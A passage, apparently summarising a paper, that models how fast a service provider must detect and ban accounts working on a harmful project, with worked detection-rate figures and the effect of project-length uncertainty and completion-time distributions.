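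Required detection rates are also less fragile than predicted probabilities. To keep the completion probability of a fixed-length project at or below a target $P^*$, the provider needs

$$g \ge \frac{\ln(1/P^*)}{c-m}$$

To limit the completion probability to 1% for a 30-day project with a two-day delay, the provider needs a detection rate of 0.16 per day, or a mean detection time of 6.1 days. The high elasticity helps the provider here, because a target ten times stricter requires a detection rate only 50% higher. Uncertainty about the project's length also affects the required detection time less than it affects the predicted completion probability. If the project could take anywhere from 20 to 40 days, the required mean detection time ranges from 3.9 to 8.3 days, a factor of about two, while the predicted completion probability at a detection rate of 0.1 per day ranges from 17% to 2.2%,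 a factor of more than seven.

The provider can then compare the required detection rate with the results of tests on planted accounts. If even the lowest rate consistent with those tests is well above the 0.26 per day required for a 20-day project, the provider doesn't need to know the exact rate. *Defense in Depth* gives a similar requirement for computer security, where the number of layers must exceed the time it takes to discover and expel an attacker divided by the time the attacker takes to break one layer. The paper presents its model as a source of intuition, not exact specifications.

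The required detection rate still depends on how completion times are distributed. If bans are immediate, limiting attacker success to 1% requires a mean detection time of 6.5 days when every project takes exactly 30 days, but about 7 hours when completion times are exponential with the same mean. The exponential requirement is much stricter because 1% of attackers in that model finish within the first 7.2 hours. Before relying on the easier requirement, a provider would need evidence that almost nobody can finish that quickly.
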